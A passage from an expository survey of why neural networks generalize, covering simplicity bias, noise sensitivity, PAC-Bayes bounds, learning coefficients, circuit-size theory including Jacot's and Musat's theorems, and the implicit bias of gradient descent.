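well-chosen flips. The second theorem says that if the flips are random, the number needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3. For strings of 784 bits, the size of an MNIST image in black and white, these figures are about 4.3 and 260. By contrast, if we pick a function uniformly from all possible functions of n bits, a single well-chosen flip is almost always enough, and random flips change the answer after two on average.

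A rough calculation explains the second result. In a wide random network, the outputs for different inputs behave like correlated Gaussian variables. Flipping one bit changes the output by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most 2/√n times the output's typical size. After h random flips, these changes add up to about 2√(h/n) times that size, so the output is unlikely to change sign until h is around n/4.

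Training can override this bias, since a network trained to output the last bit of its input is always one flip away from a different answer. De Palma and colleagues trained 400 networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits. On random strings, the distance to a different answer stayed close to the predicted 4.3 flips. On test images, it averaged 10.5 flips when the network classified them correctly and 2.3 when it did not.

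### Why transformers struggle with parity

Transformers are more strongly biased toward low-sensitivity functions than recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on bit strings with random labels. Both learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but when both fitted the data perfectly, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

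In a transformer, attention lets each position take a weighted average over all the others. Changing one of n bits usually changes such an average by about 1/n, so its effect disappears as inputs get longer. Layer normalization can restore the effect, because dividing a layer's values by their spread magnifies differences when the spread is tiny. With some weights, a transformer can compute parity this way. But Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that parity has only very sharp minima. If a transformer computes parity, random changes to its weights, however small, will on average make it do about as badly on sufficiently long inputs as if it always output zero.

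Hahn and Rofin confirmed this with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It hardly changed for majority or for the first bit of the input, and was orders of magnitude lower for both. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. The transformers learned functions that were less sensitive than the true ones. Parity became easy to learn when the transformer could write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, because each step depends on only two bits.

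The proof concerns very long inputs and describes the loss near a solution, but it doesn't show what training does. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) made the argument about volume more precise. For almost every weight setting of a transformer that is wide enough for its depth, every sufficiently large input length has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weight settings that compute it at all lengths have zero volume.

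The first-bit function has no such inputs either, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Its average sensitivity is only 1, so it would not have stood out by that measure. Yet Kövér and colleagues' transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths. We may therefore learn little about training on inputs of realistic length from a proof of zero volume for unlimited lengths.

Evidence from language is less direct. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues built copies of a text collection that preserve only interactions among a limited number of tokens. Transformers trained on the original text learned interactions among few tokens before those among many. Vasudeva and colleagues extended average sensitivity to inputs other than bits. Lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness and flatter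 minima, according to the summary of their results in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025).

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue for applying noise to the whole input instead of one token at a time. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens had a large influence on the output, far fewer than average sensitivity implies. Noise stability, which is high when noise sensitivity is low, also gave tighter limits on the weight at high degrees, about nine times lower for RoBERTa. Rewarding stability during training made small transformers generalize sooner on artificial tasks.

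A preference for insensitive functions can also keep a network from learning the true rule. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on bit strings in which some bits are wrong. The function that best predicts the output from a corrupted input is often less sensitive than the true rule, because noise removes the effect of products of many bits. Transformers learn this less sensitive function instead of the true rule. LSTMs also fail, but by overfitting.

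### Simple and sensitive

Low noise sensitivity doesn't imply a short description, or vice versa. A one-line program can compute the parity of a million bits, yet parity's noise sensitivity is almost 50%. Now suppose we choose half of a million bits at random, flip them, and take the majority of all million. Flipping those bits doesn't change how often noise alters the answer, so the noise sensitivity is still 14%, as it is for ordinary majority. But describing the function requires specifying which bits to flip, which takes about a million bits.

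De Palma and colleagues conclude from their theorems that a random network is exponentially unlikely to compute parity, even though parity has low Kolmogorov complexity. So random networks do not favour every function that a short program can compute.

### The share of weight settings

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this bias by drawing a network's weights at random and recording which function resulted. The network had seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 output bits describes the function completely. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

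Some functions appeared very often, although ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice if all these functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the most common one accounted for roughly 1% of all draws. Extending this formula to the rarest functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but no sample could confirm most of that range.

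To measure simplicity, they computed the Lempel–Ziv complexity of each string of answers. This compressibility score counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through the string, and is related to the method common file compression programs use. All the common functions had low scores.

Information theory explains why common functions should be simple. If a short program can generate outputs from random numbers, it also defines a code for those outputs, in which the likelier ones get shorter strings. An output with probability p then has a description of about log₂(1/p) bits, plus the length of the program. So a common function must have a short description, but nothing in the argument makes every function with a short description common. (Parity is an example of a rare one.) Valle Pérez and colleagues write the resulting limit as

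P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity score and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

The probabilities also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with two measures of sensitivity, so the experiment can't show which kind of simplicity matters. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real data. They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings.

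Suppose we draw random weights until a network fits the training data. The probability of getting each function that fits is proportional to its share of the weight settings. If one function has a share of 10^−10 and another has 10^−20, the first is ten billion times more likely. This procedure is equivalent to Bayesian inference with the shares as prior probabilities. It should generalize well if the true function has a large share. In the seven-bit experiments, networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent generalized better when the true function had a lower Lempel–Ziv complexity, and badly when it was complex.

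### A bound from the share

The argument also leads to a PAC-Bayes bound over functions instead of weights. Let P(U) be the share of weight settings that fit all n training labels. If the prior is the distribution of functions from random weights, and the posterior is the same distribution restricted to functions that fit, the divergence between them is simply ln(1/P(U)). With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the average test error ε of the networks that fit satisfies

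−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ( ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

P(U) is also called the marginal likelihood of the data. With 10,000 examples, two classes and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10% if one in 10^452 random weight settings fits the labels. For random labels, P(U) averages 2^−10,000, and a P(U) of that size gives a bound of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues describe their bounds as relatively tight and found that they followed the true error across several architectures and data sets.

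Some of the remaining looseness follows from the formula. If the training examples are added one at a time, P(U) is a product with one factor per example. Each factor is the share of networks that fit the new example among those that fit all the earlier ones. The term ln(1/P(U))/n therefore averages over all of learning, including the early stages when most networks were still wrong. If the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, this average is about twice the final error. Examples that most of the remaining networks get wrong raise it further.

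No one can estimate P(U) for a realistic data set by drawing random weights, because no draw would ever fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated it by treating the network as infinitely wide, which makes its outputs Gaussian variables with known correlations, so the result is not a strict guarantee for the finite network. The result also applies to randomly drawn weights, not trained ones. Applying it to ordinary training requires what they call an informal assumption, that stochastic gradient descent samples the perfect fits "close to uniformly".

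### Does gradient descent matter?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard and colleagues, tested this assumption. They trained the same architecture many times and counted how often it arrived at each function, meaning each pattern of answers on a set of test images. They compared these frequencies with the probabilities under random sampling, again estimated with Gaussian processes. The two correlated closely over many orders of magnitude, and training mostly found functions that had high probability under random sampling. Mingard and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradient descent is not the main source of the preference, though it has smaller effects.

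Even with a close correlation over many orders of magnitude, test error can differ by a few percentage points, which matters in practice. The comparison also relied on an approximation of random sampling. Later studies sampled the weights directly, which is possible only for very small training sets because each additional example can halve the chance that random weights fit the whole set.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained small image classifiers with several methods that do not use gradients. One method drew random weights until a network fitted a handful of training images. These networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent that had similar training loss, after correcting for the scale of the weights. Gradient descent was therefore not necessary for generalization in these small problems.

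Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that, with few training examples, wider networks generalized better if gradient descent had trained them, but random networks that fitted the same data did not improve with width. Extra depth made both kinds worse. So in their experiments the preference built into the architecture explains the effect of depth, while the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. The benefit of width was one of the original puzzles, going back to the experiments of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro in 2014.

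Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that random sampling generalizes if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. A wide network computes the same function as the narrow one if some of its units copy the narrow network and the others have no effect on them. If this fixes 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, about one in 2^8,000 random weight settings computes the true rule, so random sampling will probably find a fit after trying little more than 2^8,000 settings. Those settings were drawn without looking at the data, so they can be treated as a hypothesis class of that size. With 50,000 examples, the finite-class bound limits the test error to about 0.11.

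The number of examples needed thus depends mainly on the size of the narrow network, even though the wide one may have far more weights. The theorem assumes that a narrow network fits the data, and it does not apply to gradient descent. A search through 2^8,000 settings is also infeasible.

### The local learning coefficient

Random sampling considers the whole space of weights, but a training run ends at one point. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the volume of good solutions around such a point. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

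ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights precisely enough for the lower loss takes λ more bits.

If the loss for a single weight u is u², it stays below 0.0001 for u between −0.01 and 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, that range widens to between −0.1 and 0.1, and λ is only 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because changing other weights can offset many changes in one weight.

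The Hessian, which most sharpness measures use, cannot distinguish u⁴ from a flat direction, since the curvature at zero is zero for both. The learning coefficient λ also stays the same when the weights are smoothly rescaled, so it avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection to sharpness. Watanabe proved that Bayesian prediction from n examples has an expected excess loss of about λ/n under suitable conditions. No comparable theorem covers networks trained by gradient descent.

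Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed a practical way to estimate the local coefficient. Their method takes noisy gradient steps from the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and measures the average rise in loss. The estimate depends on settings such as the step size, so unlike λ, it is not exactly invariant.

More recent work has mainly used the coefficient to follow training and measure compressibility. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2025) tracked it in small transformers. Training fell into distinct periods in which the coefficient rose or fell, and these coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) related the coefficient to description length. In the Pythia language models, the estimated coefficient correlated closely with how well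 the models withstood compression, such as storing the weights with fewer bits. This supports the link between volume and description length in much larger models than the seven-bit network, but it doesn't show that a low coefficient causes good generalization.

### The choice of activation function

Whether a neural network prefers simple functions depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. In De Palma and colleagues' results on bit flips, the dependence on n stays the same for other activation functions, but the constant factor can change greatly. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and sufficiently large random weights, the constant can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep network of this kind can be very sensitive to bit flips at any realistic input size.

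Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this effect to vary the preference for simple functions. They trained tanh networks on functions of a few bits, starting from random weights of different sizes. Networks with large initial weights had a weaker preference and generalized worse on simple targets, even though they fitted the training data. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, and the networks that generalized well had a preference strong enough to cancel this growth.

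*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), by Teney and colleagues, tests whether the usual preference for simple functions is always best. They searched for activation functions suited to particular tasks and found real tasks on which the standard ones are not optimal. They note that researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error, largely by improving results on images. The experiments used simple fully connected networks to isolate the effect of the activation function, but other parts of larger architectures may already weaken the preference.

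## Circuit size (2025–2026)

Circuit size measures how much work it takes to compute a function, which noise sensitivity and the share of weight settings do not measure. A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each compute the AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits, which come from the input or from other gates. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it.

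A circuit can use an intermediate result many times and build complicated steps out of simple ones. Four gates compute the parity of two bits a and b, as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). A chain of 19 such blocks, each combining the previous result with one more bit, computes the parity of 20 bits with 76 gates, while a list of all the inputs with an odd number of ones would have 524,288 entries. So parity is simple by this measure, despite its high noise sensitivity.

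Reuse also lowers Kolmogorov complexity, but no algorithm can compute it, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Circuits have no loops and always stop, so one can find the circuit size of any function on n bits by trying every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on.

A program that repeats one short step a million times is short, but because circuits have no loops, the obvious circuit for it needs new gates for every repetition. A program that runs for T steps becomes a circuit of at most about T log T gates, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). Circuit size thus depends on running time as well as description length.

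### Counting circuits

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, derives a generalization bound by counting circuits. (The paper first appeared in November 2025.) In a circuit with T gates, each gate has one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two of the T gates, so there are at most 3T² ways to choose it. That gives at most

(3T²)^T

circuits. If we fix T in advance, the finite-class bound for a circuit that fits all n training examples is

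test error ≤ ( T ln(3T²) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

With 1,000 gates, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.30.

This count leaves out the wires that come directly from the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 24,576 bits, and including them as possible inputs to each gate raises the bound to 0.43. A circuit of 1,000 gates also can't use most of those bits, because its gates have at most 2,000 incoming wires. Even with the simpler count, the bound is below 0.5, the error rate of guessing between two equally common answers, only for circuits with fewer than about 1,600 gates.

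A circuit translated directly from a neural network is far bigger than that. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes several hundred gates, so a circuit that copied the small AlexNet, which has 1.4 million weights, would have hundreds of millions of gates. The bound for that circuit would be in the hundreds of thousands. A much smaller circuit might compute nearly the same function, but nobody knows how to find it or show that it doesn't exist.

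Researchers can find exact minimum circuits only for tiny functions. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) finds them for all 65,536 functions from four bits to one. Negating or reordering the inputs doesn't change the number of gates needed in the type of circuit it uses, so it only has to solve 222 of these functions. For each one, the method writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some circuit with r gates computes the function. To show that r is the minimum, a solver has to prove that no solution exists for any smaller number of gates. The table of all inputs and outputs for a CIFAR-10 image classifier would have 2^24,576 rows, far too many for this method.

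Mathematical arguments don't help much either. Counting shows that almost every function of 20 bits needs more than 30,000 gates, because there are 2^1,048,576 such functions and far fewer circuits with 30,000 gates or fewer, but it doesn't identify any of the difficult functions. No one has shown that circuit size must grow faster than in proportion to the number of input bits for any function whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. Threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a fixed number, are a discrete version of neural networks. Nobody has proved that any explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates even in threshold circuits with only two layers, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*.

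### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a given function. The input is s and the function's complete truth table, which has 2^n entries for a function of n bits. The partial version specifies the function's outputs for only some inputs, and the circuit may output anything for the rest. This version corresponds to learning, because a training set is also a list of inputs with their outputs.

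Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of easy yes-or-no problems, and NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. MCSP is in NP because anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on every row of the table. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that if it is easy, so is every other problem in NP.

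Researchers in Russia were studying circuit minimization in the 1950s as a typical problem that seemed to require exhaustive search. Leonid Levin, a founder of the theory of NP-completeness, tried and failed to prove MCSP NP-complete. Whether it is NP-complete was still open in August 2025, according to *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025), and Jacot described the question as open in March 2026.

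A 2017 result by Murray and Williams helps explain the difficulty. As *Structural Complexity of One-Factor Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2026) notes, they proved that if MCSP is NP-hard under a very simple kind of translation between problems, then strong lower bounds on circuit size follow. Researchers have been unable to prove such bounds for decades.

Two variants of circuit minimization are known to be NP-hard. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) cites a proof for functions with several output bits, and *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) cites a result for partial functions, which are specified on only some inputs. A training set specifies a function in this partial way, so finding the smallest circuit that fits it is hard in the worst case, unless P equals NP.

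AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, the theorist Lance Fortnow listed the main results in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). MCSP was not among them, and Fortnow wrote that none of the solutions brought an answer to P versus NP any closer.

Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Hardness proofs for some relatives of MCSP relied on this hypothesis, such as those for finding the smallest formula for a function or estimating the size of the smallest circuit without NOT gates. Those proofs now rest on a false assumption, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out about such results in general in *The Exponential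 Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute a certain function of a matrix. It does not address the minimization of Boolean circuits. P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). MCSP is in NP, so a proof that it is hard would also show that P ≠ NP, and nobody has found one.

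### Circuits for real-valued functions

Jacot argues that a version of the problem may be more tractable for functions with real-number outputs, such as those that neural networks compute. A circuit can only approximate such a function f. It receives the inputs as binary numbers and returns a binary number. Let C(f, ε) be the size of the smallest circuit whose root-mean-square error is at most ε. Jacot classifies functions by how fast this size grows as the permitted error shrinks:

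C(f, ε) ≤ c · ε^(−γ).

Halving the error multiplies the permitted number of gates by 2^γ. For typical functions with d inputs and k derivatives, the smallest possible γ is about d/k, so a function with 1,000 inputs and one derivative can have a γ of 1,000. Composition lowers γ, just as it lowers ordinary circuit size. If a function is composed of steps that each have two inputs and one derivative, γ is only about 2, however many inputs the function has.

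It also determines how fast the generalization bound improves. An approximation with error ε has about ε^(−γ) gates, and by the counting argument that many gates add about ε^(−γ)/n to the squared error, apart from logarithms. Setting this equal to ε² gives a squared error of about

n^(−2/(2+γ)).

The error falls as n^(−0.5) when γ = 2 and as n^(−0.1) when γ = 18. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, from measurements in which their test loss fell as n^(−0.095), though the formula gives about 19 for that exponent. The estimate is rough because it treats an upper bound as exact and applies a formula for squared error to a different loss.

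### Why averages stay cheap

A set of functions is convex if every average of its members also belongs to it. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex minimization problem is also a global minimum. The set of functions computed by small circuits doesn't seem to be convex, because the obvious circuit for the average of a million functions contains a separate circuit for each one.

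Jacot proves that the set of functions with exponent γ is convex, up to a constant factor, if γ is greater than 2. The constant doesn't depend on how many functions are averaged.

The proof starts by sampling functions at random. The average of 1/ε² randomly chosen functions is usually within about ε of the average of all of them, however many there are. Computing each chosen function to accuracy ε takes ε^(−γ) gates, so the total is ε^(−γ−2) gates. This total doesn't depend on the number of functions, but the exponent of 1/ε is too large by 2.

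Multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique from numerical simulation, removes the excess. For each function, it uses a series of circuits with errors 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The output of the most accurate circuit equals that of the crudest one plus a series of corrections, each the difference between two neighbouring circuits. Corrections between crude circuits are large, so estimating their average takes many samples, but each sample takes little compute. Accurate circuits take more compute to run, but the corrections between them are so small that a few samples are enough.

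Suppose γ = 4. Each step to a cruder level then uses 8 times as many samples, but each sampled circuit has a sixteenth as many gates, so the level needs half as many gates in total as the one before. All the levels together need less than twice as many gates as the most accurate level, which needs about ε^(−γ). If γ is below 2, the crude levels account for most of the gates, and the total exceeds ε^(−γ). Jacot therefore calls the case γ > 2 "harder than Monte Carlo". The randomness is needed only for the proof, because if random choices achieve an error of ε on average, at least one particular choice has an error no larger than ε, and a fixed circuit can contain it.

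The constant can be very large. For γ = 18, the formula in the proof allows the average to have over a billion times as many gates as the limit for a single function. Jacot did not try to find the best constant.

Jacot rewrites circuit minimization as a convex problem with a separate variable for every possible circuit. The number of circuits grows exponentially with their size, so solving the problem would still take more than polynomial time in the worst case, even though it is convex.

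### Pruning a residual network

Circuits are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them gradually. Jacot therefore relates them to residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to the values it receives. Pruning links the two, because if we can delete most of a network's connections without changing its output much, a small circuit can compute nearly the same function.

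Multiply each weight θᵢ by Pᵢ/λᵢ, where Pᵢ is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λᵢ. The weight's average value stays the same, but if λᵢ is small, Pᵢ is usually zero and the connection disappears. Let gᵢ be the typical size of the derivative of the output with respect to θᵢ. If the changes are small enough, the average squared change in the output is about

θ₁²g₁²/λ₁ + θ₂²g₂²/λ₂ + …,

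and the expected number of remaining connections is at most λ₁ + λ₂ + …. For a given error ε, the best choice makes λᵢ proportional to |θᵢ|gᵢ. The number of remaining connections is then at most R_lin²/ε², where

R_lin = |θ₁|g₁ + |θ₂|g₂ + ….

For example, if a network has a million weights and each contributes 0.00001 to this sum, R_lin is 10. For an error of 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough. Each connection is kept with a probability of about 1%, and the weights of those kept are multiplied by 100.

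R_lin is a weighted sum of the sizes of the network's weights, in which a weight contributes little if the output hardly depends on it. Dinh and colleagues changed the sharpness of a ReLU network by rescaling its layers. This rescaling doesn't change R_lin, because when a weight grows by some factor, the derivative of the output with respect to it shrinks by the same factor.

But the formula assumes small changes, and deleting 99% of the connections is a large one. Jacot therefore proves the theorem for a larger measure, R. For each hidden unit, R multiplies the size of an incoming weight, the size of an outgoing weight, the largest value that the incoming connection carries, and a limit on how strongly later layers can amplify a change in the unit's output. It adds up these products within each layer, raises each layer's total to the power 2/3, adds the results, and raises that sum to the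 power 3/2. The limit on amplification is a worst case, like the spectral norms in the older bounds.

### From networks to circuits and back

Jacot's main theorem connects R and circuit size in both directions, for any ω greater than 1. This summary omits constants, logarithms and some technical conditions.

- If ResNets can approximate a function to within ε with R growing as ε^(1−ω), then circuits with about ε^(−2ω) gates can do so too.
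- If circuits with about ε^(−ω) gates can approximate a function, and it is smooth enough, then ResNets can do so with R growing as ε^(1−ω).

The first part follows from the pruning argument, since R²/ε² is then ε^(−2ω). For the second part, Jacot builds a network that simulates the circuit. It represents bits as +1 and −1, AND as the minimum of two numbers, OR as the maximum, and NOT as a change of sign. A few ReLU units can compute each operation. For inputs between grid points, the network runs the circuit on nearby grid points and takes a weighted average of the outputs.

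The exponents of the two parts differ by a factor of two, so translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. A network with the smallest possible R is therefore only guaranteed to yield a circuit no larger than the square of the optimal size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the resulting circuit could have a million, which with 50,000 examples would raise the counting bound from 0.30 to about 575.

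Jacot suspects that the loss is this large only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For compositions of smooth steps, the exponent rises only from d/k to (d + 3)/k, where d is the number of inputs to the worst step and k is its number of derivatives. With d = 10 and k = 1, the exponent rises from 10 to 13 instead of to 20.

R measures a mixture of smoothness and circuit size, so a function with a small circuit can still have a large R. For example, a rule that outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it takes a single comparison, so its circuit is tiny. But a network can approximate the jump at the threshold only with a steep slope, which makes R large. The generalization bound based on circuit size does not require the function to be smooth.

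### Whether training minimizes the measure

Jacot presents the theorem as evidence that deep learning finds nearly the simplest algorithm that fits the data. The theorem compares the smallest values of two measures but doesn't show that training minimizes either. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, not R. Jacot hopes to find a measure that is convex, suits gradient descent and satisfies a similar two-sided bound, and then prove that gradient descent minimizes it.

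Cryptography limits what such a proof could achieve. If a training method always found, in polynomial time, a circuit whose size was at most the square of the smallest size that fits the data, then by the counting bound it would learn every function with a small circuit from a moderate number of examples. But some cryptographic functions have small circuits and outputs that no fast algorithm should be able to predict. Goldberg and colleagues explain that learning arbitrary small circuits is intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures. If those conjectures are true, no practical training method can come close to minimizing circuit size on every data set. A method might still do so on photographs or text, but a proof would need an assumption about the data.

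Parity gives a further reason for doubt, since its circuits are small but transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs.

### Weight size and the shortest program

An ordinary network resembles a circuit because it applies each layer once. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, reusing its weights as a program reuses a line of code. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for some looped networks, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function is closely related to the length of the function's shortest program.

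The theorem concerns a transformer block that runs repeatedly and gains one more position of memory at each step, without limit. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of a fixed number δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. Without this condition, a single weight could store any amount of information in its digits. Let N be the sum of the squared weights divided by δ². If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest possible N for a network that computes it is approximately

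K / log₂ K,

and the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K grows. The same holds for other powers of the weights, from the first power upwards.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, so the network has at most N non-zero weights. Once the unused units are removed, recording each weight's position takes about log₂ N bits. The weights' values add only a constant multiple of N bits, so the whole description has about N log₂ N bits.

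The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries of a large weight matrix, with every non-zero entry equal to δ. The position of each non-zero entry can encode nearly log₂ K bits. A small additional circuit reads the pattern, and a fixed set of weights runs the program.

The approximation becomes accurate only for extremely long programs. For a program of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's formula for the matrix gives about 375,000 non-zero weights. Even for a program of 2^100 bits, the formula gives over a third more than K / log₂ K.

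Musat also derives an Occam bound from N. If N is 1,000, the description has about 10,000 bits plus an unspecified multiple of 1,000, so with 50,000 examples and no training mistakes, the bound is at least 0.14. N is a poor measure of description length for large networks with ordinary weights. In a looped network with 1.4 million weights of typical size 10δ, each weight adds about 100 to N, and the formula gives nearly 4 billion bits. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take only 45 million bits.

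The result applies to the global minimum of training loss plus a penalty on the weights, with the strength of the penalty matched to the complexity of the task. Musat makes no claim about whether training reaches this minimum. No algorithm can always find it, because such an algorithm could estimate Kolmogorov complexity far better than is possible for any algorithm. The theorem also doesn't cover most current networks, although language models that write out intermediate steps before answering loop in a related way.

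Small weights and random weights lead to different conclusions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that ordinary networks with random weights favour simple functions, but Musat could not extend this to looped networks. The difficulty arises when the weights of ever larger looped networks are drawn independently from the same distribution and the expected number of non-zero weights approaches a limit. If the limit is infinite, networks with small weights almost never occur, and if it is finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. In the infinite case, it remains open whether random weights favour short programs in some other way.

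## What is proved about the solutions gradient descent finds (2017–2026)

Jacot's and Musat's theorems concern the smallest possible value of a measure, and neither shows that training reaches it. Since 2017 other theorists have started from the training method instead, asking which weights gradient descent arrives at when many settings fit the data perfectly. They call its preference for some fits over others its implicit bias, because nobody programmed it. They have complete proofs for linear models and partial ones for deep networks, where they have also proved that several natural guesses are wrong.

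### Linear regression

Suppose a linear model has one training example, with input x = (1, 2) and label 5. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so the weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all fit perfectly, as do infinitely many others. With squared loss, the gradient is always a multiple of x, so every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), where the only perfect fit is (1, 2). Its length is 2.24, the smallest of any perfect fit, compared with 5 for (5, 0).

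The same proof works for many training examples. The gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs. Any other perfect fit makes the same training predictions, so it differs from gradient descent's solution by a vector v that is perpendicular to every training input. By Pythagoras, the other fit's squared length is larger by ‖v‖². If the weights start somewhere other than zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting point. From (3, −1), for example, it reaches (3.8, 0.6).

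The solution found depends on the training method and on the units of the inputs. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, may find a different fit from gradient descent. If it always changes the weight with the largest gradient, it ends at (0, 2.5) in this example. If the first input is multiplied by 10, gradient descent finds a model equivalent to (4.8, 0.1) in the old units. Which solution counts as "smallest" therefore depends on the choice of features, much as description length depends on the choice of code.

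### Classification and the maximum margin

The usual losses for training classifiers approach zero as the margin grows but never reach it. No finite weights minimize them, so the weights grow without bound, and only their direction affects the predicted class.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when gradient descent trains a linear classifier, the direction of its weight vector w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This holds from any starting point if some linear classifier gets every training example right, the loss has an exponential tail (as the logistic loss does), and the step size is fixed and small enough.

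With the loss e^(−margin), each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−margin). An example whose margin is 10 larger than the smallest margin contributes about 22,000 times less than the example with the smallest. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the decision boundary therefore determine the direction of the weights almost entirely, and the maximum-margin classifier is a combination of exactly those examples.

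The direction of the weights converges extremely slowly to the maximum-margin direction. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 0.5), so w₂/w₁ should approach 0.5. If gradient descent starts at zero and takes very small steps on the exponential loss, the weights are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t), where t is the step size times the number of steps.

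| t | Training loss | w₂/w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 1.25 × 10^−3 | 0.600 |
| 10^6 | 1.25 × 10^−6 | 0.550 |
| 10^12 | 1.25 × 10^−12 | 0.525 |

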